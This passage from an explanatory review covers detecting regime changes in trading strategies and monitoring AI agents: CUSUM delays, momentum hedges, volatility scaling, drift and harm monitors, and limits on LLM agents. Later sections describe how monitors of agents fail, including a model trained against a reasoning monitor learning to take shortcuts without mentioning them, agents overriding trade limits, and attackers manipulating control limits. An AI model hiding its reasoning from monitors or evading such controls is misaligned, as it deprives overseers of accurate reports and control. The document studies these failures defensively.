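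Irreversible actions have a similar effect. A trader can usually close a losing position after an alarm and keep the remaining money, but an agent can't recall a confidential file it has sent to the wrong person. Where one action can cause most of the possible damage, the last term of the formula outweighs the rest, and detecting the change in 50 tasks instead of 500 prevents little of the damage. The owner therefore has to limit what the agent can do before any alarm.

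### When the new state is unknown or the data are not independent

All these delays are calculated as if the owner knows both the old state and the new one. In practice the owner usually has to guess the new state. Suppose the monitor is set to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent, but the true rate rises only to 1.5 per cent. The running total drifts upwards only if the rate is above about 1.8 per cent, so at 1.5 per cent it keeps falling back to zero. An alarm then depends on a chance run of failures and takes several thousand tasks on average. If the rate instead jumps to 10 per cent, the same monitor needs about 80 tasks.

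A monitor tuned to a fall in the Sharpe ratio from +1 to −1 takes about 640 trading days to detect a fall from +1 to zero. Lorden and Pollak (2005) study how to detect a broad range of possible changes quickly. One practical approach is to run several CUSUMs, each tuned to a different change, and accept a slightly longer delay for each.

The Sharpe ratio before the change is uncertain too. Kurth and colleagues estimate it at 0.84, with a standard error of 0.27. If the true ratio was 0.57, one standard error lower, a monitor tuned to detect a fall from 0.84 to 0.12 would give a false alarm about every six years instead of every ten.

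The basic formulas also assume that observations are independent, which matters most when failures cluster. A single faulty database can cause seven failures in a row, enough to push the running total from zero past the threshold of 7.19. If failures typically come in pairs, the agent's monitor gives false alarms roughly 20 times as often as the formula predicts. To correct for this dependence in the second DX fleet, Barton and colleagues widened the margins of error by a factor of about 2.5, which implies that the fleet's trades provided only about a sixth as much evidence as the same number of independent trades would (1/2.5² = 0.16).

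Veeravalli and Banerjee describe extensions of the CUSUM for dependent data, which come close to the shortest possible detection delay when false alarms are rare. But these extensions need a correct model of the dependence, and an owner who has seen only one regime may not have the data to build that model.

A single extreme return can set off a false alarm in the volatility monitor, even when returns are independent. Under the first-order rule, the monitor's threshold is 7.8, and a move of five standard deviations adds 8.7. If returns followed a bell curve, a move that large would occur about once in 7,000 years, but such moves are much more common in real markets. The owner can prevent these false alarms by capping each return at four standard deviations, but the cap also discards some of the evidence from the first day of a real crash.

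## Tests of regime-aware monitoring and control in finance

A backtest of a monitor can suffer from look-ahead bias even when the monitored strategy uses only past data. Daniel and Moskowitz found this bias in Grundy and Martin's 2001 study of cross-sectional momentum. After a market fall, momentum has a strongly negative beta, which an investor can offset by buying the market index. Grundy and Martin argued that this hedge greatly improved momentum's results before the Second World War, but they set each month's hedge using the beta measured over that month and the next five.

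Daniel and Moskowitz used daily data to compare two versions of the hedge, one based on the beta over the next 42 trading days and the other on the beta over the previous 42. Between 1927 and 1939, the hedge based on future betas avoided the crash. The hedge based on past betas did not soften it and left the investor worse off than not hedging. Over the whole of 1927–2013, the hedge based on past betas did no better than not hedging.

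Hedging with the future beta works so well because that beta reveals whether the market will rise or fall. Suppose the market rises by 10 per cent in one bear-market month, when momentum's beta is −1.51, and falls by 10 per cent in another, when it is −0.70. Momentum loses about 15 per cent in the first month and gains 7 per cent in the second. An investor who knows the future betas holds 1.51 units of the index before the rise and 0.70 before the fall, which cancels both results. An investor who knows only past betas might hold about 1.1 units both times, and would lose about 4 per cent in each month.

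### The two-year flag as an alarm

Daniel and Moskowitz's two-year bear-market flag worked much better. It was on in 14 of momentum's 15 worst months, but it was on in 183 months overall, so most of its alarms look false.

Those false alarms cost little, because momentum's market-adjusted return in flagged months was about −0.06 per cent a month, give or take half a point, compared with 1.98 per cent in the others. Without the adjustment, momentum lost 0.67 per cent a month in flagged months. An investor who stayed out of momentum in every flagged month would have raised the average return from 17.9 to about 19.3 per cent a year, before trading costs.

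The flag missed January 2001, when momentum lost 49 per cent, because the market had peaked only ten months earlier and its return over the previous two years was still positive.

The flag can come on late. If prices move steadily through a bull and then a bear market of Zakamulin's average size and length, the two-year return turns negative only 13 months into the 16-month fall. The flag is then on for the last three months of the fall and the first twelve of the recovery. In this example, a fall that lasted only a year would not trigger it.

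An investor who sold shares on this alarm would hold them through most of the fall and miss the first year of the recovery. The delay helps a momentum strategy, because momentum crashes come in rebounds. The same alarm can help one strategy and harm another, so a test on one is weak evidence of its value for the other.

Hindsight may have influenced the choice of a two-year window, but Cooper, Gutierrez and Hameed had already reported in 2004 that momentum earned less after the market had fallen over three years. An alarm based on their finding would have been on in March 2009, because the market had lost 45 per cent over the previous two years and only a gain of more than 80 per cent in the year before that could have offset the loss. The idea therefore passed at least one test on a crash that came after the research.

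### A hidden-state model in real time

The real-time version of Daniel and colleagues' calm-and-turbulent model had a stricter test. Momentum lost more than 20 per cent in five of the 400 months from September 1977 to December 2010. Before each of those months, the model had estimated the probability of turbulence at above 90 per cent. January 2001 is very probably one of the five, since it was momentum's worst month of the period in Daniel and Moskowitz's data.

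The table shows what an investor would have earned, before trading costs, by leaving the momentum strategy whenever the probability passed a threshold. Months out of the strategy count as zero return.

| Rule | Months out | Average return over all 400 months (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay in | 0 | 1.22 |
| Leave above 50% | 79 | 1.38 |
| Leave above 90% | 41 | 1.63 |

The higher threshold did better because momentum still made money, on average, in months when the model's estimated probability was between 50 and 90 per cent, which nobody could have known in 1977. The researchers also designed the model after 2009, so they knew what kind of crash it had to detect, even though its parameters were estimated only from past data. The model was less useful for moderate losses. Of the 26 months in which momentum lost at least 10 per cent, 12 came when calm was the more likely state under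 the model.

Recession dates would have been a poor substitute for this model. They become known only months later, and Daniel and colleagues found little relation between recessions and the probability of turbulence.

The alarm would also have been less useful to someone who simply owned shares. When Daniel and colleagues fitted the model to the whole of 1929–2010, the market earned 0.61 per cent a month above the risk-free rate in calm months and 0.44 per cent in turbulent ones, while momentum's return fell from 1.53 to −0.47 per cent. Selling shares in turbulent months would have avoided a lot of volatility but given up most of a normal return.

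### Scaling positions by volatility

A strategy's owner can shrink its positions as risk rises instead of switching it off. *Momentum has its moments* (Barroso and Santa-Clara, 2015) reports that this almost eliminated momentum's crashes. According to CXO Advisory, Barroso and Santa-Clara measured the volatility of momentum's daily returns over the past six months and sized the position to target volatility of 12 per cent a year. If recent volatility was 24 per cent, they halved the position. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.53 to 0.97, and the worst monthly loss shrank from 80 to 28 per cent.

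This method requires a forecast of momentum's volatility, but not of the market's direction. Momentum's volatility is fairly predictable, as one month's volatility explains 58 per cent of the variation in the next month's. The market's volatility accounts for only 23 per cent of momentum's, so monitoring only the market's volatility would have missed much of the change in risk.

Moreira and Muir, in *Volatility Managed Portfolios*, reported similar gains for the whole share market, several other share strategies and a currency strategy. They argue that expected returns do not rise in proportion to volatility. For example, if volatility doubles while the expected return stays at 6 per cent, an investor takes twice the risk for the same reward, and should hold less.

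Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, tested the idea on 103 share strategies. They divided each strategy's position by the variance of its returns in the previous month and compared Sharpe ratios with and without this scaling.

| Basis of the strategy | Number tested | Higher Sharpe ratio with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 9 | 9 |
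| Profitability | 22 | 15 |
| Trading data | 21 | 11 |
| Value | 19 | 7 |
| Accruals, intangibles and investment | 31 | 10 |
| The whole market | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 103 | 53 |

Volatility scaling helped all nine momentum strategies, five of them by a statistically significant margin, but only 44 of the other 94 strategies. This supports Barroso and Santa-Clara's result for momentum but counts against volatility scaling as a general rule. For the whole market, scaling raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

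Moreira and Muir's case rests partly on combining the scaled and unscaled versions of a strategy. The scaled version can improve such a mix even if it is worse on its own. In the larger sample, 77 of the 103 scaled strategies appeared to add value in this way. But the best mix depends on average returns and risks that investors learn only at the end of the period. When Cederburg and colleagues estimated the mix from past data, it did worse than the original strategy in 72 of 103 cases. The relation between the two versions was unstable, so a mix that had worked in the past was often wrong for later years.

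Frequent changes in position also cost money. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, cite work by Barroso and Detzel in which trading costs wiped out the gains from scaling individual strategies. Their own portfolio combines several strategies and changes the weight on each as market volatility changes. They report that, on new data and after trading costs, it beat a portfolio with fixed weights. So poor results for single strategies don't rule out gains from managing several together.

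### Forecasting returns as well as risk

Daniel and Moskowitz went a step further than Barroso and Santa-Clara by forecasting momentum's return as well as its risk. Their dynamic strategy sets the position in proportion to

forecast return / forecast variance

If the forecast return halves while volatility doubles, the position falls to an eighth of its size. If the forecast is negative, the strategy bets against momentum. The forecast is lowest in volatile bear markets, when crashes are most likely. The strategy roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio of ordinary momentum, and it beat both ordinary and volatility-scaled momentum in each of four periods of about 25 years.

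By their figures, with all versions set to the same volatility of 23 per cent, scaling momentum by volatility gained about 14 percentage points a year more than ordinary momentum and the market could explain. Adding the return forecast gained about 7 points a year more than volatility-scaled momentum and the market could explain.

The second gain also depends more on hindsight. In the 2014 paper, the return forecast comes from a regression fitted to the whole history, so the position for July 1932 relied partly on data from 2009. Daniel and Moskowitz found that the same design improved momentum in other countries and asset classes, so the US result is less likely to be an accident. But those markets shared some of the same crises, including 2009.

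The dynamic trend strategy of Goulding and colleagues relies less on hindsight. It follows the 12-month signal when the 12-month and two-month signals agree. When they disagree, it blends the two according to what has usually happened in that market after similar disagreements. After a rebound, for example, the 12-month signal is short and the two-month signal is long. Equal weights leave the investor with no position, while a weight of 75 per cent on the two-month signal leaves the investor half long. The researchers calculate the weights only from earlier data and update them every 30 months.

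At 10 per cent volatility, the dynamic strategy earned 3.4 per cent a year from 2009 to 2019, compared with 0.3 per cent for the 12-month rule. It trades more than the 12-month rule, but was still more profitable over 1990–2022 as long as trading costs stayed below 0.29 per cent of the amount traded.

The design still reflects hindsight. Goulding, Harvey and Mazzoleni (2020) described the blending method for share indices in a draft of December 2020, after the weak decade had ended. They knew by then that slow signals had reacted late and that fast ones had often given false alarms. The 3.4 per cent estimate is also noisy, at only about 1.1 standard errors above zero.

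The years after the draft are a better test. The averages that Goulding and colleagues report imply that the plain 12-month rule finished roughly 10 percentage points ahead of the blend over 2021 and 2022. A blend that cuts its position when the signals disagree will lag when the old trend resumes. Two years are too few to show that the method has failed, but they don't support the idea that it had solved the problem.

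Levy and Lopes (2021), in *Trend-Following strategies via Dynamic Momentum Learning*, test a model that adjusts the speed of its trend signal. For each of 56 futures contracts, the model uses past returns over different periods to estimate the chance of a positive return next month, favouring the periods that have predicted best recently. Its Sharpe ratio was 52 per cent higher than the standard trend rule's. During the 16 months of the 2009 rebound, it gained 22 per cent while the standard rule lost 25 per cent.

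A simpler version that could also switch between periods but assumed a constant relation between past and future returns still improved the Sharpe ratio by 44 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing the speed of the signal. The data end in September 2020, and the researchers knew about the 2009 rebound when they designed the test, so this too is weaker evidence than a live record.

### The dispute over pockets of predictability

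Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023), in *Pockets of Predictability*, reported that US share returns are predictable in short spells separated by long unpredictable periods. Their model forecasts the market's return from a variable such as the dividend yield or a short-term interest rate. A monitor compares the model's recent errors with those of a simple historical average, and an investor uses the model only when this comparison indicates that it will be more accurate.

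In a replication, also called *Pockets of Predictability*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) found that the original code had used data from after each date as well as before it. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, accepted this and traced the error to an old function that they had compiled under a misleading name. As with the momentum hedge, the forecasts used only past data, but the monitor also used future data. Once corrected, the monitor found many more pockets, some lasting a single day, and much of the evidence that investors could have profited from them weakened or disappeared.

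Farmer and colleagues then proposed shrinking each forecast two-thirds of the way towards zero, which made the monitor steadier, and counting a pocket only after it had lasted 21 trading days. They say the main conclusions hold again with these changes. Under the corrected monitor, pockets cover 27 to 32 per cent of the time, depending on the forecasting variable. Many of them may still be noise, since only 11 of the 54 pockets were statistically significant when the model used the dividend yield.

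In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) tested 19,440 versions of the revised method, and most did not reproduce its strong results. One combined strategy had an alpha of 4.51 per cent a year with Farmer and colleagues' settings. Allowing for a time trend in the monitor, as the original paper had done, cut this to 1.65 per cent. Shrinking the forecasts towards the historical average instead of zero cut it to 1.05 per cent.

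The 19,440 versions of the method overlap, and some are less sensible than others, so the share that fail is not the probability that the method is wrong. The bigger worry is that Farmer and colleagues chose the new settings after seeing the corrected method do badly, which makes it easy to fit those settings to the same data. Predictability also weakened after 1990. With trading costs of 0.05 per cent, the strategies' Sharpe ratios from 1990 to 2016 were no better than that of buy and hold. The pockets of predictability may exist, but there is little evidence that an investor could still profit from them.

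### Regime models in 2026

Newer regime models are built more carefully to keep out future data. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) reports that many early studies estimated regimes once on a fixed sample or updated them infrequently. It re-estimates its own model as data arrive and chooses the number of regimes by how well the model predicts the next observation.

Re-estimating the model can change the numbering of its hidden states, which is arbitrary. "State 1" may mean a calm market this month and a turbulent one after the next update, so the software has to match old states to new ones. A control that confused the two would raise exposure in turbulent markets instead of cutting it.

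Some models also penalize changes of state to prevent brief false switches. *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026) describes this approach and cites earlier work in which protection against losses often came with noisier estimates. However, the penalty will also delay a model's response to a real change.

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) applies regime-aware control to a learning agent that divides money among assets. A hidden-state model labels the market as bull, bear or crisis using eight measures, such as volatility, drawdown and the correlation between shares and bonds. The label is one of the agent's inputs and also determines which thresholds apply to its portfolio. During the training period, annual share volatility was 9 per cent in the bull state, 18 per cent in the bear state and 44 per cent in the crisis state.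 This gap should help the model detect a severe crisis quickly, but a slow decline with ordinary volatility would be harder to detect.

A regime-aware strategy can look promising in the data used to build it and still do badly on later data. *When the Rules Change* (2026) combines a regime-switching model with a filter that extracts trading signals. The patterns looked promising in the original data, especially during the 2020 crisis. The researchers then froze all parameters at the end of 2022 and ran the strategy through 2023 and 2024. Its Sharpe ratio over those two years was −1.65, low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Freezing the parameters kept the later data from influencing the model, but it also prevented the model from adjusting to new conditions, so a version with regular updates might have done better.

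### Cutting risk or predicting direction

Cutting exposure when risk rises has worked better than predicting the market's direction, but mainly for momentum strategies. Risk is easier to forecast because momentum's volatility tends to persist from month to month, whereas Garg and colleagues' four market states explain very little of the market's next return. Zakamulin's finding that trend-following strategies should often hold almost nothing in bear markets also supports caution over prediction.

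A good forecast of risk doesn't guarantee a better result, because investors may earn more for bearing the extra risk. Cederburg and colleagues estimated that scaling would improve about 66 of their 103 strategies if volatility persisted but had no relation to future returns. It improved only 53, which suggests that returns tended to be higher after volatile months, so cutting exposure also gave up some of the reward. Momentum is different because its returns are lowest when its risk is high, so investors give up little by cutting exposure then.

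Volatility scaling can also create a new risk, because the usual version increases positions in calm markets as well as cutting them in turbulent ones. In the tests by Cederburg and colleagues, the scaled momentum position was typically about the same size as the original, but in one month in a hundred it was more than 8.6 times as large. A sudden crash after such a calm spell would do far more damage to the scaled strategy than to the unscaled one. An owner can prevent this by capping the position at its normal size, though this gives up some of the gains in calm markets.

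## Tests of monitors and limits on AI agents

A monitor for an AI system can track the system's inputs, its actions, or the outcomes of those actions. Data on inputs and actions are available immediately, while outcomes can take weeks to appear. But outcomes are the only direct evidence of harm, and a monitor that doesn't track them can miss some of the worst changes.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age. If a hospital starts treating more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions stay accurate because the training data included plenty of young adults. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the patients' ages may not change, but the model will dangerously underestimate children's risk. In the notation used earlier,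 P(x) changes in the first case and P(y | x) in the second.

An input monitor would raise an alarm about the young adults but not the microbe. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves that input monitors cannot avoid missing changes of the second kind. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after a change, so does anything calculated from them, including a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. An alarm based on such figures goes off equally often before and after the change.

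Sanderink also tested this on images. Average uncertainty over 10,000 pictures separated corrupted pictures from clean ones with a score of 0.955, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the pictures stayed the same and only the correct answers changed, the score was exactly 0.500.

Monitors of an agent's actions are limited for the same reason. An agent with a fixed policy chooses its actions from its inputs, so if the inputs look the same, the actions will too. An action monitor can detect when an agent starts doing something new, but not when its usual actions have become wrong. Losses may eventually show up in the agent's account balance or memory, which changes its inputs. An outcome monitor can detect both problems, but only after the results arrive and someone recognises the bad ones.

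The owner still has to investigate after a correct alarm about changed inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the alarm doesn't show how the change affects the model, and that the cause may be a fault in the data. For example, a sudden rise in patients' recorded ages could mean older patients or a software error.

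### From any change to harmful change

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting any change in a model's data. The best method ran old and new data through an already trained classifier and tested whether its outputs differed. This is useful if every change deserves an investigation, but in a busy system the inputs change all the time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, track the error rate instead. Their monitor raises an alarm only when errors have risen by more than a tolerance the owner sets in advance. They trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits and then altered the digits in several ways. Only one alteration, moving and distorting the digits, consistently made the classifier much less accurate, though it looks harmless to a person.

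Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also lets the owner check after every result. A standard test is valid only if the owner checks once, at a time fixed beforehand. When they simulated repeating a test with a 10 per cent error rate as data came in, the chance of at least one error quickly rose above 10 per cent. Their bounds keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen limit.

When conditions drift, the monitor averages errors over the whole period of use, so it can be slow to raise an alarm. Suppose an agent fails 1 per cent of its first 10,000 tasks and 3 per cent after that, and the owner wants an alarm when the average passes 2 per cent. The average reaches 2 per cent only after another 10,000 tasks. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every step, so some tests use only recent data.

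Prinster and colleagues treat detecting a change as betting. Their monitor compares each new error with a stored set of errors from normal times. An error larger than 98 per cent of the stored ones gets a score of 0.02. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on low scores. In a simple version, a score of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, a score of 0.50 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 0.98 multiplies it by 0.52. The alarm goes off if the stake reaches 100. If nothing has changed, every score is equally likely and the gambler can't expect a profit, so the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. Twelve scores of 0.02 in a row would trigger the alarm.

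The method, called a weighted conformal martingale, also gives more weight to stored cases that resemble the new inputs. When more young adults arrive, the monitor compares errors on their cases mainly with errors on those of earlier young adults, to avoid a pointless alarm. A second monitor tracks the inputs alone. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

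The table compares how many observations, on average, this betting monitor and the error-rate monitors of Podkopaev and Ramdas take to raise an alarm after a harmful change of that kind.

| Data | Betting, 1% chance of any false alarm | Error rate, same limit | Betting, one false alarm per 20,000 | Error rate, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
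| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Prinster and colleagues emphasise that their method is more than three times as fast, which is true under the stricter limit. If the owner can accept an occasional false alarm, the advantage is much smaller, and it disappears on the bicycle data. Both methods need the true outcome of each case, so any wait for outcomes adds to these delays.

Several methods try to detect harm without knowing outcomes, which the field calls labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate the first one's errors, and its limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about those estimates. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for disagreement between models, but its detection rates varied noticeably from run to run. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which covers models for tabular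 data, raises an alarm only with evidence of both a change and likely harm. Requiring evidence of harm can only remove alarms, but no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the data have changed. Sanderink's argument implies that none of these methods can detect a change that leaves the inputs exactly the same.

Alarms are also hard to check afterwards. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that an alarm shows at most an apparent difference between the batches of data the monitor compared. Dividing the same data differently might have produced no alarm, and there is often no independent record of when conditions changed.

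### When a good alarm doesn't pay

Sanderink's main example is a model that ranks up to 100 US shares with exposure to AI, backtested from 2016 to 2025. In 2021 its rankings became slightly worse than chance, and market volatility gave no warning. A monitor that used returns from before the end of the holding period detected such breaks a median of 25 trading days sooner than one that used a slow average of completed results.

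Stopping trading after poor results still made the strategy worse. The version that did this was out of the market 47 per cent of the time. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.88, compared with 2.73 without controls, and its worst drawdown in a crisis improved only from 7.4 to 6.7 per cent. The monitor was better than chance at identifying bad days, but the strategy missed more in gains than it avoided in losses. This is one backtest of one model, and the result could differ for a strategy with larger crashes.

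### Monitors of agents' behaviour

An LLM agent can change in more ways than a share-ranking model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and refusal rules as possible sources of change.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the quality of a model's replies gives early warning of mistakes. Three models tracked quantities with exact right answers, such as budgets and stock levels, through 100-turn conversations. Accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 per cent within twenty turns. The coherence of the replies fell far less, and their wording became more stable. A model that has made an early mistake can go on reasoning consistently from the wrong figure.

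None of the quality measures gave a reliable warning across models, partly because the main monitor averaged over 20 turns and so had no reading until accuracy had largely collapsed. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current figures kept accuracy 52 to 59 points higher. This worked much better than any alarm, though in ordinary use no summary is guaranteed to be correct. The models were also fairly weak by 2026 standards; one was GPT-4o mini.

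Monitors that check agents' actions have had mixed results. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a monitor that flagged dangerous tools at the moment of use caught 44.7 per cent of safety violations, often too late to prevent them. A language model acting as judge caught 52.6 per cent but wrongly flagged 38.2 per cent of safe runs. Showing it three steps of context raised detection to 57.9 per cent and false alarms to 47.1 per cent. A statistical model of how runs develop detected over 90 per cent of violations, with under 15 per cent false alarms.

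The published margins of error imply only about 38 violations and 34 safe runs, so these figures are rough. Even 15 per cent is a high false-alarm rate when violations are rare. If one run in 100 led to a violation, only about 6 per cent of alarms would be real.

Two simulations reported cleaner results. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated a group of agents with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. One monitor tracked only the prohibited action. The other compared the whole pattern of actions with the expected one:

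M₂ = 1 − D(observed, expected) / ln 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 if the patterns match and 0 if they have nothing in common. Both monitors had a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent. The whole-pattern monitor gave a warning a median of 65 steps before the prohibited action made up more than 10 per cent of decisions, compared with a median of 12 steps for the other monitor.

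This lead comes largely from the test's design. The simulated agents spent 70 steps rearranging harmless actions before moving towards the prohibited one. If they had gone straight to the prohibited action, the whole-pattern monitor would have lost most or all of its lead. The false-positive rate also makes the monitor look better than it should, because the team measured it in episodes without any drift. A bank's mix of decisions changes when it launches a new product, and the monitor could raise a false alarm then.

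Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated a monitor of agents' written reasoning. It converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers and compares the recent average with a baseline average. For the most important agents, the baseline used 500 samples and the recent average used 100. A common way to set the threshold for the difference is to split the 500 samples in half and see how far apart the two halves' averages usually are. But an average of 100 samples is noisier than an average of 250, so a healthy agent's comparisons have 1.5 times the variance that this method assumes (1/500 + 1/100, against 1/250 + 1/250).

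With that threshold, the monitor flagged healthy agents in the top tier about 90 per cent of the time. After Narayanan and Nagaraj recalibrated it for the correct sample sizes, the monitor classified all 17 agents correctly, ten as healthy and seven as drifted. The drift they had added was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so this result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect smaller changes.

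Neither simulation included a language model. The agents were formulas in one and random numbers in the other. Such simulations can expose mistakes like the wrong threshold, but they can't show how often real agents drift, how far they drift, whether harmless changes come before harmful ones, or how many false alarms ordinary work would cause. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies cumulative-sum alarms to agents' behaviour, but only to four kinds of failure that the researchers injected and a program can verify. Earlier work had catalogued 14 kinds.

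Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a further weakness. As Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge, that reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Training a model against a monitored signal could make its reasoning less faithful and the monitor less useful. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, for example, it may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. A monitor that counted mentions would then show a big improvement even if the model took just as many shortcuts.

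### Safeguards on the DX trading fleets

Barton and colleagues examined three safeguards on their second fleet, whose agents used the same leverage in calm and volatile markets.

The first safeguard was an instruction to calculate and state, before each trade, how far the price could move before a forced liquidation. Agents did this in 45 per cent of the turns in which they opened a position, and their position sizes were no different. Trades with the statement ended in liquidation 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others. The statement plainly didn't restrain the agents, but it probably didn't cause the extra liquidations either, since Barton and colleagues think that agents made it mostly when they were already trading aggressively.

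The second was a screen that used a small language model to assess the risk of each trade. It added useful information only once it had the written order, so it could not warn of a dangerous situation before the order was written. When it flagged the riskiest 10 per cent of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations. A simpler screen based on 25 market and account measures caught 57. Flagging orders at random would have caught about 20.

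Barton and colleagues call this result provisional. About 70 of the roughly 640 flagged orders would have ended in liquidation, and the screen missed another 134 that did. A cruder rule, reviewing every order from momentum agents on the highest frequency setting, might have worked better. It would have caught 128 liquidations while checking about as many orders. That comparison benefits from hindsight, because nobody had identified those settings in advance, but an owner could now test the rule on new trades.

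The third was a pair of fixed exits, which close a position after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. When applied to the fleet's past trades, they improved the average result by 39 basis points per position, with a margin of error of about 18. Around 60 per cent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The rest came mostly from keeping profits that the agents had lost. Half of the positions that were at some point at least 3 per cent ahead had closed at a loss.

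The exits did not make the fleet profitable, and the best of 16 exit rules tested still lost 9.5 basis points per position. The simulated exchange left out slippage, so the real benefit of the exits may be smaller. A software fault also left 24 of 35 new positions without exits during one 48-hour period.

### Limits that need no alarm

A fixed exit rule works whether or not anyone has noticed a new regime. So do caps on size, staged deployment and human approval of irreversible steps, but their drawbacks continue when conditions are good.

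In the earlier calculation of detection delays, a strategy earned 10 per cent a year until conditions changed and then lost about 11 per cent before the alarm. A cap that halved the strategy's size would save about 5.5 points at each change and cost 5 points in every good year, so on average it would pay only if changes came about once a year. The better argument for a cap is that it limits a single large loss that comes before any alarm. In August 1932, an investor with half their money in momentum would have lost 37 per cent of the total, compared with 74 per cent if all of it had been in momentum.

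A cap on single actions can fail if the actions add up. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 transfer, which is normal once but looks like fraud when an agent sends five in a row to the same destination. The software that carries out the action also has to enforce the cap. In the second DX fleet, owners' written strategies routinely overrode the setting meant to limit how often an agent traded.

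Marín and Chaudhary propose limits that the control system can tighten automatically but never loosen, so that an attacker can't gradually manipulate it into allowing more. They have not yet tested this on real agents. A likely drawback is that the effects of false alarms accumulate. If each one halves an agent's spending limit, three reduce it to an eighth of the original until a person restores it.

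Staged deployment gives an agent more freedom as its record grows. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe five levels, from human review of every output to checks after the fact. An agent moves up only with formal approval and can move down at once after a violation. They list delay, lost business and unnecessary restrictions as drawbacks but don't measure them. Like a short backtest, a stage also tests only the conditions that occur during it, and will probably miss a rare regime. Staging is therefore much better at limiting the damage from faults that appear early than at preparing for a regime that hasn't occurred yet.

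Human approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) built a system that reviews what an agent did after it left its task. If the agent only read data, the system returns it to an earlier point. If the agent changed anything, the system calls a person. In a test on 40 tasks, a GPT-4o agent scored 35.3 per cent normally, zero after a malicious instruction, and 27.5 per cent with the recovery system. But the test covered only agents that had read data. The system also depended on an outside detector to identify roughly where the trouble began, which approval before an irreversible step doesn't require.

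Human approval takes a lot of work. If 100 agents each complete 200 tasks a day, one task in 20 needs approval, and each approval takes three minutes, reviewers face 1,000 approvals and 50 hours of work a day. Under that pressure, they may start approving requests without reading them. Their skills can also fade. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a credit analyst who hasn't exercised judgment for years can't properly review a credit agent, and they recommend regular practice on realistic cases. Waiting for approval can also be expensive when prices are moving, so an owner might exempt actions that reduce risk, such as closing a losing position.
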